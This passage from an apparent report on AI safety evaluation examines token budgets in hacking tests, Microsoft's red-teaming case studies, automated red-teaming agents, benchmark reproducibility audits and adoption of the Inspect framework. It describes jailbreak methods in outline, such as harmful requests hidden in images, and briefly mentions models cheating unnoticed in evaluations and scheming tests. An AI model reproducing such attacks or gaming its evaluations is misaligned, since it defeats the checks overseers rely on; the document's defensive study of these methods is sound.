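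The shortfall is worst on the hardest tasks. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI found that the minimum number of tokens any agent had needed to solve a task rises with the time a person would need. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A low limit therefore effectively excludes the long tasks from the test but barely affects the short ones. The exact relationship is uncertain. AISI reports that the tokens needed grow at most in proportion to human time, but its rough example, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour, implies faster growth.

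Anyone running a ready-made hacking test in Inspect on a small budget should check how many attempts ended at the budget limit before concluding from the failures that the model can't do the tasks. AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high for very short runs, which rarely succeed. It falls as runs get longer, then rises again when the extra length mostly prolongs hopeless attempts. Cost per success is useful for judging value for money, but it is a poor guide to the limit of a dangerous capability. Suppose 100 attempts at $5 each produce 25 successes, and 100 attempts at $10 each produce 30. The smaller budget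 has the lower cost per success, at $20 compared with $33. But the larger budget produces five more successes for an extra $500, and a serious criminal would probably pay $100 for each of them.

AISI suggests that larger token budgets help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little where it gets weak feedback or none. A larger budget for the insurer's chatbot is unlikely to change whether it makes a promise in its reply, though a larger budget for whoever is attacking it might. A single attempt in these experiments was affordable, at about $10 on average for AISI's longest runs, but the total for many tasks and repeats may not be.

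### What Microsoft automated and what its people found

Experiments on defences and budgets leave out much of a tester's work, including deciding what to test. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes this work at Microsoft, where the red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team, which also makes PyRIT, wrote the paper about its own work and had no comparison group.

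The team used PyRIT to automate tasks that grow with the number of tests, such as varying prompts and scoring answers. Repeating an attack many times let them estimate how often a failure would occur. PyRIT's model-based scorers worked well for simple judgements, such as whether an answer contained hate speech. They were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related subjects, and in several operations the team had to ask specialists to judge the answers.

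The paper's five case studies include failures that a standard scan of the model would probably miss:

- A system that accepted both text and images usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the same kind of request arrived in an image.
- A team member connected a language model to speech software and produced a working prototype of an automated telephone scammer.
- The team held long conversations with chatbots in the role of people in distress, and began writing guidelines with experts in psychology and medicine on what counts as a harmful reply.
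- To test an image generator for gender bias, the team requested 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people in them by hand.
- A video application used an outdated component with a well-known type of security flaw, which could have given an attacker access to internal systems.

The flaw in the video application was outside the language model, so no set of prompts would have exposed it. The tests on distress and gender bias involved no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harm to an ordinary user who encounters a failure by accident is probably worse than the same content produced for someone who deliberately sought it, yet most research concentrates on deliberate attacks. The same concern applies to the insurer, whose most likely victim is an anxious customer who asks a muddled question after a cancelled flight and believes an incorrect answer.

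Some of these tests also used automation, so the work wasn't neatly divided between people and software. Once someone has decided to test for gender bias, a program can request 50 images more easily than a person can. The paper doesn't count the problems that PyRIT found, those that people found without it, or those that both would have found. The team chose the case studies to illustrate its lessons. The cases are good evidence that there are important failures that a prompt library doesn't cover, but they don't show how common those failures are.

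The team reports that basic techniques often worked as well as attacks that use a model's internal calculations, and sometimes better. It also cites a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have fooled a phishing detector. The people who made the pages had used simple tricks, such as cropping or stretching a logo. A library of simple attacks may therefore be closer to what real attackers do than the most advanced research methods are. But a simple trick may still be missing from every library, and the phishing tricks drew on knowledge of how the pages would look to victims.

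### Agents that put the tests together

If knowing what to try is the scarce skill, a language model might supply it. In Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, the user describes a situation, and an auditor model explores it in conversation with the target model, playing the part of a user and simulating any tools the situation requires. A judge model then scores the transcript. PyRIT's attack loop has the same three roles, but Petri is meant for exploring behaviour such as deception as well as extracting forbidden text. Petri makes an adaptive test almost as easy to start as a scan, but the user still has to think of the situation, and the result depends on how well the auditor and judge models perform.

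Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), who all work for the security company Dreadnode, claim in the subtitle of *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* to cut red-teaming "from weeks to hours". An operator describes a test in ordinary language, and their agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scorers, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Operators need access to Dreadnode's platform to use the agent.

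The researchers tested the agent on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. The agent pursued 68 harmful goals with three kinds of attack, sometimes altering the prompts, and made 7,727 attempts in 674 attacks. The run took about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. No team carried out the same test by hand or with PyRIT, so the "weeks" figure, unlike the three hours, was not measured. The researchers also say that a full assessment would take days, and that they have not compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

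The headline attack success rate of 85% is also doubtful. The paper classifies 401 of the 674 attacks as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals, so full and partial successes make up 62%. The 85% counts all 573 findings that scored at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 152 more than the 421 full and partial successes, and the paper rates exactly 152 findings as low severity. The headline rate therefore seems to include 152 answers that the paper classifies as refusals.

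Kimi K2 served as both attacker and judge, a setup garak's developers advise against. The paper's rates for the three kinds of attack, 96% to 100%, can't average 85%, so some of its figures are probably based on goals and others on attacks.

Even a corrected rate wouldn't show that the agent found more than a simpler test would, because the experiment had no baseline of sending Llama Scout the 68 requests unchanged. The goals came from Dreadnode's own collections, so the agent varied how to attack but not what to look for. An operator can enter her own goal, which would help the compliance officer a good deal, but the experiment didn't test how well the agent handles a goal like hers.

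Dreadnode's researchers have some separate evidence in favor of automation in general. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a 2025 study, which two of them co-wrote, of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 hacking challenges involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. This is compatible with the competition in which people beat the automated search, because that competition counted a challenge as broken if anyone in the group broke it, which favors a large group of people trying different attacks. People who automate their attacks may also be more skilled than those who don't, which would explain some of the 22-point gap.

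### Looking for what a library leaves out

Another approach tries to find the holes in a set of fixed tests without attacking anything. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns. Each pattern has a label that describes a concept, such as "cooking time durations in recipe instructions". The researchers run benchmark questions through a model, record which concepts become active, and note how well the model does. Its score on concept *c* is a weighted average:

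$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{ci}}{\sum_i s_{ci}}$$

Here *m*ᵢ is the model's mark on question *i*, from 0 to 1, and *s*꜀ᵢ is how strongly the concept is active in that question. A score near zero suggests that the model is weak on that concept, and a concept that is rarely active suggests a gap in the benchmarks.

Among the concepts least covered by ten common benchmarks was the assistant keeping professional boundaries when asked to role-play. Concepts missing altogether included "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements", which might matter to an insurer. Most of these benchmarks test facts, reasoning and maths, so their neglect of refusals is unsurprising. The method is more useful for showing test designers where to look for gaps.

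The researchers, most of whom were at Google DeepMind at the time, also compared their method with garak in work first released in December 2025. They excluded jailbreaks, which their method doesn't analyse, and kept 11 of garak's 33 probe categories. The method flagged every category in which garak had found a weakness, and several others.

| Model | Categories compared | Weak according to garak | Also flagged by the new method | Total flagged by the new method |
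|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 9 | 2 | 11 |

The paper reports this as recovering 100% of garak's findings, but the totals make that much less impressive. On Gemma, the method flagged all 11 categories, so it was bound to include garak's nine. On Llama, it flagged nine of the 11. A method that picked nine categories at random would include all three of garak's about half the time:

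$$\frac{\binom{8}{6}}{\binom{11}{9}} = \frac{28}{55} \approx 51\%$$

The researchers didn't write new prompts for the additional weaknesses and check the answers, so it's unclear whether those weaknesses are real. Some could be artefacts, because, as Bohacek and colleagues point out, a concept may score badly only because it tends to appear in difficult questions. A tester could use the list to decide which prompts to write next, but not as a count of what garak missed. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, or to that of a similar model, so it suits open-weight models best.

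### What fixed tests do better

Fixed tests can detect regressions, where a change to a system breaks something that used to work. None of these experiments measures that advantage. A company that deploys somebody else's model may face a regression whenever the supplier updates it.

Suppose the insurer has expanded its test to 200 prompts and sends each one once before and once after an update. The old chatbot fails on 20 prompts and the new one on 32. Eighteen prompts fail both times, two fail only before the update, and 14 fail only after it. If the update had made no real difference, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction. The chance of a split at least this uneven would be:

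$$2 \times \frac{\binom{16}{0}+\binom{16}{1}+\binom{16}{2}}{2^{16}} \approx 0.4\%$$

The compliance officer can be fairly confident that the update made the chatbot worse, and she has 14 prompts to show the supplier. If she had written 200 new prompts for the second test and the failure rates had still been 10% and 16%, a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. An adaptive attacker makes the comparison even harder because it sends different messages on every run, so a higher failure rate may be due to chance.

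Regressions are common enough to be worth looking for. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection, even though they did better on average. The tests measured capability rather than safety, but a chatbot's refusals could also get worse from one model to the next. AISI could detect the declines only because it had given successive models the same tasks.

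Bullwinkel and colleagues also value shared benchmarks, which make models easy to compare and take much less human effort than red-teaming. At Microsoft, partner teams run the standard safety benchmarks, while the red team looks for new kinds of harm and problems specific to a product. A small company can't divide the work between departments, but it can run old prompts automatically while its one knowledgeable employee works on new ones.

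Developers can weaken this benefit by training or tuning against the same prompts. Some of the low success rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned were for defences that developers had designed using known attacks. Keeping some prompts private and regularly adding new ones helps.

Adaptive testing is a good source of new prompts for a fixed test set. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through what it calls a break-fix cycle, in which testers repeatedly looked for failures and developers tried to correct them. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a fix can introduce new problems and that red-teaming can supply material for new benchmarks. If a human or automated attacker gets the insurer's chatbot to promise a payout, the compliance officer can add the prompts from that conversation to her fixed set and run them after every later change. She should also add a few reworded versions, since a fix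 that blocks only the original wording would pass the original test.

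## Audits of shared test collections

Testers who don't want to write their own prompts can download one of more than 200 published AI safety benchmarks. A benchmark adds to testing capacity only if people other than its authors can run it, and even one that runs perfectly may not measure what its name suggests.

### Trying to run 31 benchmarks

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for every benchmark on jailbreaks, prompt injection or hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact) published between the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024. They found 31. Two doctoral researchers, one senior and one junior, separately followed each benchmark's instructions on a powerful server and gave up if the code didn't run within four hours. A benchmark counted as a success if either researcher got its code to run. The testing took more than 220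 person-hours.

The headline results are that 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification, 16% had flawless installation guides and 6% included ethical considerations. These are percentages of all 31 benchmarks, including seven with no code to run. The paper's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Outcome | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran as published | 12 |
| Ran after the researchers changed something | 9 |
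| Did not run | 3 |
| No code available | 7 |

Half of the 24 benchmarks with code ran as published. The paper reports that 61% of the repositories need modifications, but that figure is too high because it includes the benchmarks without code.

Even the benchmarks that ran took about two hours each, on average, to debug and execute. The most common obstacles were mismatched versions of software libraries and file paths that didn't exist on the researchers' server. Someone who works with this kind of code every day will recognise these problems quickly, but the insurer's compliance officer would have to hire a programmer or settle for whichever benchmark would install.

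She would also be unable to compare her results with other people's. OpenAI's Python library, which 21 of the benchmarks use, changed its commands in version 1.0. Four benchmarks used the old commands without stating which version of the library they needed, and two mixed old and new commands, so no single version would work. One of the two researchers rewrote the commands using OpenAI's migration guide, while the other added code to translate between the versions or altered the library itself.

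Both repairs produced working code, but readers couldn't detect either one from a published score. If two insurers repaired the same benchmark and reported failure rates of 10% and 14%, the difference might come from their chatbots, or from a repair that dropped an instruction before each prompt or counted an error message as a refusal. Chu and colleagues didn't compare the scores from their two sets of repairs, so they show how repairs could make results incomparable but not how often this happens.

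The study also used citations per day to estimate how widely other researchers adopt each benchmark. Citations rose with the prominence of a benchmark's best-known author (a correlation of 0.71). Benchmarks whose code ran without changes had significantly more citations than those with no available code, but benchmarks whose code needed changes did not. The study found no significant link between citations and automated measures of code quality, though with only 27 repositories it could easily have missed a moderate one. A citation also doesn't prove that anyone ran the benchmark. Still, these results give no reason to assume that a famous benchmark has well-written code.

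Only two of the 31 benchmarks had a repository with suitable guidance on handling harmful material. JailbreakBench, the source of the goals in garak's GOAT probe, has a companion collection with 940 successful jailbreak answers. These answers, which include phishing instructions, are in plain text and carry no warning. A warning probably wouldn't deter a criminal, but it would help an employee who doesn't expect to find such text on an office computer.

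### How Inspect Evals checks a test

The Inspect Evals collection is an attempt to make these repairs once, in public. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes its first eight months, by the end of which it had more than 70 evaluations. Much of the work was rewriting published benchmarks to run in Inspect. Volunteers did this in five-week cohorts of five to ten engineers, and each cohort had a project manager. They first wrote a plan for the manager and another volunteer to review, then wrote the code and checked each other's work in pairs. Reviewers also read the logs to make sure a broken tool wasn't making a model look incapable.

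To check a rewritten test, the volunteers ran it on a frontier model and compared the score with the published one. If the scores differed by more than 5% (presumably percentage points), someone had to investigate. Such gaps were fairly common because benchmark authors often leave out details such as the model's settings. To save money, volunteers often checked only a random subset, limited to $100 or 10–20% of the data.

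This check is weak when the subset is small. If a model's true score on a benchmark is 70% and a volunteer tries 100 questions, chance alone will put the result more than five points from 70% nearly a quarter of the time, even if the new code is perfect. If a bug in the code lowers the true score to 62%, the result will fall within five points of 70% about 30% of the time. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that subsets add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

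Comparing a test with published results also can't reveal a mistake in the original benchmark. If the published answer key is wrong, a faithful copy will reproduce the wrong score and pass the check.

### Staffing and new rules

The collection soon outgrew this process. By May 2026 it had more than 120 evaluations containing over 200 tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. The AI Security Institute's figure of more than 200 evaluations is therefore probably a count of tasks.

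In *Inspect Evals*, a 2025 appeal for donations, Arcadia Impact, the non-profit then running the collection, said it expected £53,000 from the Institute for September to November. This would pay for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, and it had asked for three. It sought another $50,000 and appears to have raised it from individual grantmakers, two of whom commented that a larger funder should take over. The appeal lists METR and both the British and American government institutes among the collection's users.

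Arcadia Impact had asked for feedback and received detailed answers from six people at UK AISI and two at its American counterpart. Some evaluations crashed. Others failed silently, for instance because a tool was badly configured or a model cheated unnoticed. Users didn't trust the code, so they ran their own checks, duplicating work in the way UK AISI had hoped to reduce by launching the collection. The maintainers had little reason to invent complaints about their own product, though they were appealing for money and so had reason to stress problems that money would fix.

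Inspect Evals has not accepted code for new evaluations since 8 May 2026. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file for a public register. Each entry points to one exact version of the code, which Inspect Evals treats as the version the submitter vouches for. This should prevent an author's later changes from silently altering a result, and an update to one test can't break another. However, most quality checks no longer keep a test out of the register. Users can see the results of these checks and decide for themselves whether the test is reliable enough to use.

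The rules for older evaluations remain stricter. Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, a fix needs its own tests, and the evaluation needs a new version number if the change could affect results. Only pre-approved contributors can now submit changes, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the download page for the November release. Others can report problems and upload logs that demonstrate them. The page lists Generality Labs, a London non-profit, as the current maintainer.

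### Repeated runs and paired comparisons

A shared framework can also make good statistics routine. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of the 445 articles on benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Inspect can provide the data for such estimates because it can repeat each question and keep every answer.

Repeating questions reduces one of two sources of uncertainty, the variation in a model's answers from one run to the next. But the benchmark is also only a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and repeats don't make that sample any larger. For *n* questions with *K* runs each, the standard error of the average score is roughly:

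$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}/K}{n}}$$

*V*between is the variance between questions in how often the model gets them right, and *V*within is the average variance between runs of the same question. Abbas and colleagues estimate both by running 100 randomly chosen questions ten times each. They then choose a number of runs per question, *K*, large enough to make *V*within/*K* much smaller than *V*between, because repeats beyond that would add little.

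In an invented case, a model scores 70%, the variance between questions is 0.15 and the variance between runs is 0.06:

| Test | Answers to pay for | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 100 questions, five times each | 500 | ±7.9 points |
| 100 questions, ten times each | 1,000 | ±7.7 points |
| 200 questions, once each | 200 | ±6.4 points |

Doubling the number of questions helps more here than running each one ten times, and it takes a fifth as many runs. Repeats matter more if the tester cares only about those particular questions. For example, the compliance officer might need repeats to learn how often her chatbot fails on one especially worrying prompt.

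When two models answer the same questions, a tester can also compare them question by question. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and model B gets 62. Both are right on 58 questions, A alone on 12 and B alone on 4, and both are wrong on the other 26.

An unpaired comparison uses only the two totals. Each score has its own standard error, and the standard error of the gap combines them:

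$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100} + \frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{100}} \approx 0.067$$

The 95% confidence interval for the eight-point gap is about −5 to 21 points, so the models could be equally good.

A paired comparison gives each question a difference of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is still 0.08, but 84 of the 100 differences are zero, so they vary much less than the two models' scores do:

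$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\text{SD}_d}{\sqrt{N}} \approx \frac{0.39}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.039$$

The interval shrinks to about ±8 points and just excludes zero. An unpaired comparison would need roughly 290 questions to be as precise. Pairing improves precision because questions that are easy for both models or hard for both no longer add noise to the gap.

This result is too close to call with confidence. The interval relies on an approximation that is rough when the models differ on only 16 questions. Under the exact test that the insurer used for its chatbot update, two equally good models would produce a split of 12–4 or more uneven about 8% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so a careful tester would want more questions before choosing model A.

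Pairing requires each model's result on every question, which a published average doesn't provide. It also requires both models to have taken the same test, which is doubtful if someone has privately repaired it. Neither method is enough for a leaderboard, because a leaderboard compares many pairs. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two of the pairs would still differ at the 95% level by chance.

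### Whether safety benchmarks measure what they claim

Narrow confidence intervals don't make up for poorly chosen questions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) classified 210 safety benchmarks by hand for *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% tested only known risks with triggers set in advance, 68% relied on single-turn exchanges, and 79% reported mainly pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. The researchers describe their counts as indicative, but the proportions are high enough to suggest that a published safety benchmark will usually have several of these weaknesses.

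Failure rates can also mislead because people ask some kinds of question far more often than others. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate in each category by that category's share of real conversations:

$$\text{estimated exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real queries}$$

The paper applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The paper has arithmetic errors in two of the four categories, so the last column here is recalculated from its inputs.

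| Category | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Estimated failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The benchmark failure rate for sexual content is about seven times that for self-harm, but the estimated number of failures is about 800 times as large. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts, which is doubtful. It also ignores severity, even though a single bad answer about self-harm could matter more than a thousand explicit stories.

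The researchers then built their own benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. They used survey data to estimate how common each problem is, a clinical scale for severity, and expert judgements to check a model-based scorer. The scorer agreed exactly with the expert on 77% of 30 answers. Little of that work depends on software. They estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations about suicide attempts is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, although both models fell short in 12.5% of cases. Most of the difference comes from ChatGPT's much larger number of users.

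Another way to check a benchmark is to see whether it agrees with others meant to measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as bias or refusal, and compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models. Safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. Some benchmarks agreed more closely with others in a similar format, such as multiple choice, than with those on the same concept.

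When two bias benchmarks agree only weakly, a buyer can't treat a good score on one as evidence of a good score on the other. That doesn't prove that either benchmark is bad, since they might cover different kinds of bias, both of them important. Desai and colleagues give a more worrying example in BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do, so a model may do well on it mainly by reasoning well. They note that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark in the reports that companies publish with new models.

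### One score for several behaviours

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined a single benchmark, HarmBench. They selected it from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines five safety benchmarks into one score. Four of the five seem to test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Three of those had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, too high to separate most current models. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%.

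The researchers asked whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which of 81 models passed which of HarmBench's questions. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. With one ability, the chance that model *i* passes question *j* is:

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

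Here *θ*ᵢ is the model's tendency to refuse, *b*ⱼ is the difficulty of the question, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the question separates models with high and low tendencies. If refusal is a single trait, this equation should predict held-out results about as well as a more complicated one does.

A version with three separate abilities predicted the held-back results better in every comparison. The abilities corresponded to HarmBench's three types: plain harmful requests, harmful requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright questions differed most from the rest. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's results on these depend mostly on what it memorised in training, while its results on the others depend on whether it recognises a request as harmful and declines.

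Two models with the same total score can differ in how many dangerous requests they comply with. HarmBench has 400 questions, 100 of them about copyright. A model that passes 90% of the other questions and 20% of the copyright ones scores 72.5%. A model that passes 70% of the others and 80% of the copyright ones gets the same score but complies with three times as many dangerous requests.

Even with the copyright questions removed, separating plain requests from longer scenarios improved the predictions, though by much less. These results apply to HELM Safety's version of HarmBench, in which two language models score each answer. In the study, an answer passed only if both models gave it full marks. HarmBench's original scorer might produce a different pattern. Testers can avoid much of the problem, with no extra effort, by reporting the three types of question separately.

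### When one program writes the test and marks it

Meta's CyberSecEval shows how a flaw can enter a benchmark when developers first build it. One part of the original version tested whether models write insecure code. According to *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), the developers searched open-source software with a program that recognises insecure patterns in code. They turned the results into test questions, for example by having a language model write an instruction for each piece of insecure code, and used the same program to mark the code that models wrote in reply.

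In manual checks, 96% of the program's flags were correct and it caught 79% of the insecure code. If it flagged 30% of a model's answers, about 36% would actually be insecure. But those checks covered only answers to the test's own questions, and any weakness the program couldn't recognise was unlikely to produce a question. The 79% therefore doesn't measure how much of the wider range of security flaws the test covers.

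*CWEval* (2025), which introduced a competing benchmark, criticised CyberSecEval and similar tests on two other grounds. Their scorers inspected the code's text without running it, which can miss real flaws and flag safe code. The tests also didn't establish whether the code worked, partly because CyberSecEval's samples depended on outside software that was complicated to set up. CyberSecEval's original metric was the share of answers with no detected insecure practice, so a useless program could pass. A weak model might therefore score well by writing nothing complete enough to flag, which may help explain CyberSecEval's finding that better coding models were more likely to suggest insecure code.

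*CWEval* instead runs the code and checks whether it works and is secure, on 119 tasks in five programming languages. Its developers had an interest in finding fault with older benchmarks, but the objection about working code follows directly from how CyberSecEval calculated its score. Better installation instructions or cleaner code wouldn't have fixed the scoring problem.

### One implementation for everyone

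Abbas and colleagues warn that collections like theirs could create "evaluation monocultures that miss important capability dimensions" and spread errors to everyone who uses them. In a hypothetical example, ten organisations each write their own code for a benchmark, and each has a 20% chance of making a serious mistake. On average, two will get a wrong score, but their results will probably disagree with the others', which may alert somebody. If all ten instead use one carefully reviewed version with a 5% chance of a serious mistake, the average number of wrong scores falls to 0.5. But if the shared version is wrong, all ten get the wrong score and see no disagreement.

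Governments already share some of this code. In a statement for Arcadia Impact's appeal, a member of the British institute's staff wrote that CAISI, its American counterpart, had based its version of the Cybench hacking test on the one in Inspect Evals. A loophole in the shared code could therefore affect both institutes' results, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than if they had used separate implementations. But both can also adopt a public fix. The mistake in the 3CB hacking test, which gave agents too many submissions, is publicly known because Inspect Evals keeps a version history. An organisation with the same mistake in private code might never find it, and outsiders wouldn't know about it.

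For errors in code, then, sharing probably does more good than harm, provided that someone occasionally checks an important result with independent code. The monoculture argument is stronger for test content. Even a perfect copy of HarmBench mixes refusal with memorised text, and if every tester uses it, nobody's results will reveal the problem. But testers can share software without sharing questions. The compliance officer could run her own 200 prompts in Inspect and use its logs for a paired comparison of two chatbots.

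The new register could make the collection more varied, because authors can list tests that the central team would never have had time to review. It also returns responsibility for the code to those authors. Each entry keeps pointing to the version its submitter vouched for, but if the author stops maintaining the test, later users may again have to repair it themselves.

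## Records of use by independent evaluators, academics and small developers

Shared software and shared tests add to testing capacity only if people use them for tests they wouldn't otherwise have run. Public records rarely show this directly. Download counts run into the millions but are weak evidence of testing. The most informative accounts come from two expert organisations that were testing models before Inspect existed.

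### What the public counts measure

Inspect looks very popular judging by its downloads, but fairly modest judging by its GitHub stars. Pepy's *inspect-ai* lists 115.5 million downloads from PyPI, the main public library of Python software, including 3.7 million in the latest 30 days. These figures are undated, but they include versions released after May 2026. On GitHub, a code-hosting site, anyone with an account can bookmark a project by giving it a star. Inspect had 2,170 stars in June 2026, according to Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects.

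Most of the downloads are probably automated. Many software teams automatically reinstall their packages and test their code after each change, and Pepy counts each installation. A project that did this 200 times a day would add 6,000 downloads a month without testing any model. METR's cloud platform creates a fresh software environment for each evaluation, so it may download Inspect every time. Someone at a small company could install Inspect once and run tests with it for a year, adding only one download.

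The download figures also vary too much to reflect the amount of testing. Pepy's breakdown by version implies about 24 million downloads in the latest quarter. If 3.7 million of those came in the last 30 days, the two months before must have averaged about 10 million each. It is more likely that a few organisations changed an automated system than that evaluators cut their testing by nearly two-thirds in a few weeks.

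Some downloads come from mirrors, which are complete copies of PyPI that organisations keep for security or reliability. According to PyPI Stats, mirrors cause a jump in downloads whenever a developer releases a new version. UK AISI lists 222 releases of Inspect between 21 April 2024 and 20 May 2026, or one every three or four days. But mirrors can explain only a small part of the total. Even if 1,000 mirrors each fetched two files for 15 releases a month, they would account for 30,000 downloads, less than 1% of Inspect's monthly figure.

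PyPI Stats can give a better count by leaving out the mirrors, and *PyPI in the face*, a talk about misleading download figures, describes Pepy's numbers as inflated by comparison. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* shows how to count only downloads made with pip, the standard installer, but that count still includes downloads by automated systems.

These problems also mean that download counts can't show whether most Inspect users write their own tests, which would support the optimistic claim about free tools. The ready-made tests in Inspect Evals had about 456,000 monthly downloads, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai*, which is on a different site from the PyPI Stats above. That is about an eighth of Inspect's figure. The gap would suggest that most users write their own tests if downloads represented people, but one organisation's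 automated system could produce the same ratio.

Stars at least come from user accounts, but they measure attention, which is a poor guide to how much serious evaluators depend on a tool:

| Tool | Stars | Forks (copies made by other GitHub users) |
|---|---|---|
| garak | About 10,000 | About 1,500 |
| Inspect | 2,170 | 550 |
| Hawk, METR's cloud platform for Inspect | 52 | 35 |

The figures for garak come from Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak*, and those for Hawk come from METR's GitHub page. Hawk has by far the fewest stars, though METR, a leading independent evaluator, built it for its own work. garak has nearly five times as many stars as Inspect but fewer than half as many contributors (99 compared with more than 240).

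Contributor counts can also mislead, because they give equal weight to someone who corrected a spelling mistake and someone who wrote most of the program. An earlier snapshot from ecosyste.ms' *github.com/nvidia/garak* lists 28 people who had made 1,287 changes to garak's code. Its score for how widely the work was spread was 0.264, which means one person had made about 74% of the changes.

Microsoft's figure of more than 100 red-team operations using PyRIT is more useful than any of these counts because it refers to work people did with the tool. It doesn't show how many of those operations found something the team would have missed without PyRIT.

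### Apollo Research's switch to Inspect

Apollo Research tests frontier models for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer or user doesn't share. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, dated 13 November 2024 in its list of posts, the organisation announced that it would drop its own testing framework after a three-month trial and build all new evaluations in Inspect.

Switching to Inspect had several drawbacks for Apollo, which had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework. It expected less control over the design and longer waits for new features, and recognised that a general tool might be slower to work with than one built for its own needs. Apollo's framework emphasised type safety, which catches some programming mistakes early, and Inspect did not. Moving the old evaluations could take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

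Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests into the formats its partners used. It hoped that a common framework would make this unnecessary and let organisations work together to solve shared problems, such as secure sandboxes. Inspect's developers also impressed Apollo by often answering complicated questions within minutes or hours and adding many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. That support was probably very valuable, but it came from a government team with similar needs to Apollo's, so a different kind of user, such as an insurer's compliance officer, may not get the same treatment.

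In its Playbook announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes Apollo on "features which would take us months to build ourselves". In Apollo's post, this phrase refers to features it expected Inspect to gain later, including secure agent sandboxes and tools for studying a model's internal workings. Apollo was therefore predicting the work it would avoid, and it gave no figure for time saved. Part of the prediction came true when AISI announced its sandbox plugins the following August.

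Apollo would almost certainly have kept testing models without Inspect. It has since assessed several models for their developers, including Meta's Muse Spark and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in the comparison models. These tests probably ran on Inspect, because Apollo had committed to building new evaluations there. But Apollo's staff had to invent the situations in which a model might scheme, and only OpenAI could provide the unreleased versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that the assessment covered.

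### METR's switch and its effect on the scores

METR built its own platform, Vivaria, in 2023 and later made it open source. In January, METR (2026) published new time-horizon estimates and said it had moved from Vivaria to Inspect. It did not estimate how much time this saved, but it published a comparison of scores from the two platforms, which is more useful to other evaluators.

METR first used its old set of tasks to test five models on both:

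| Model | Time horizon with Vivaria | Time horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
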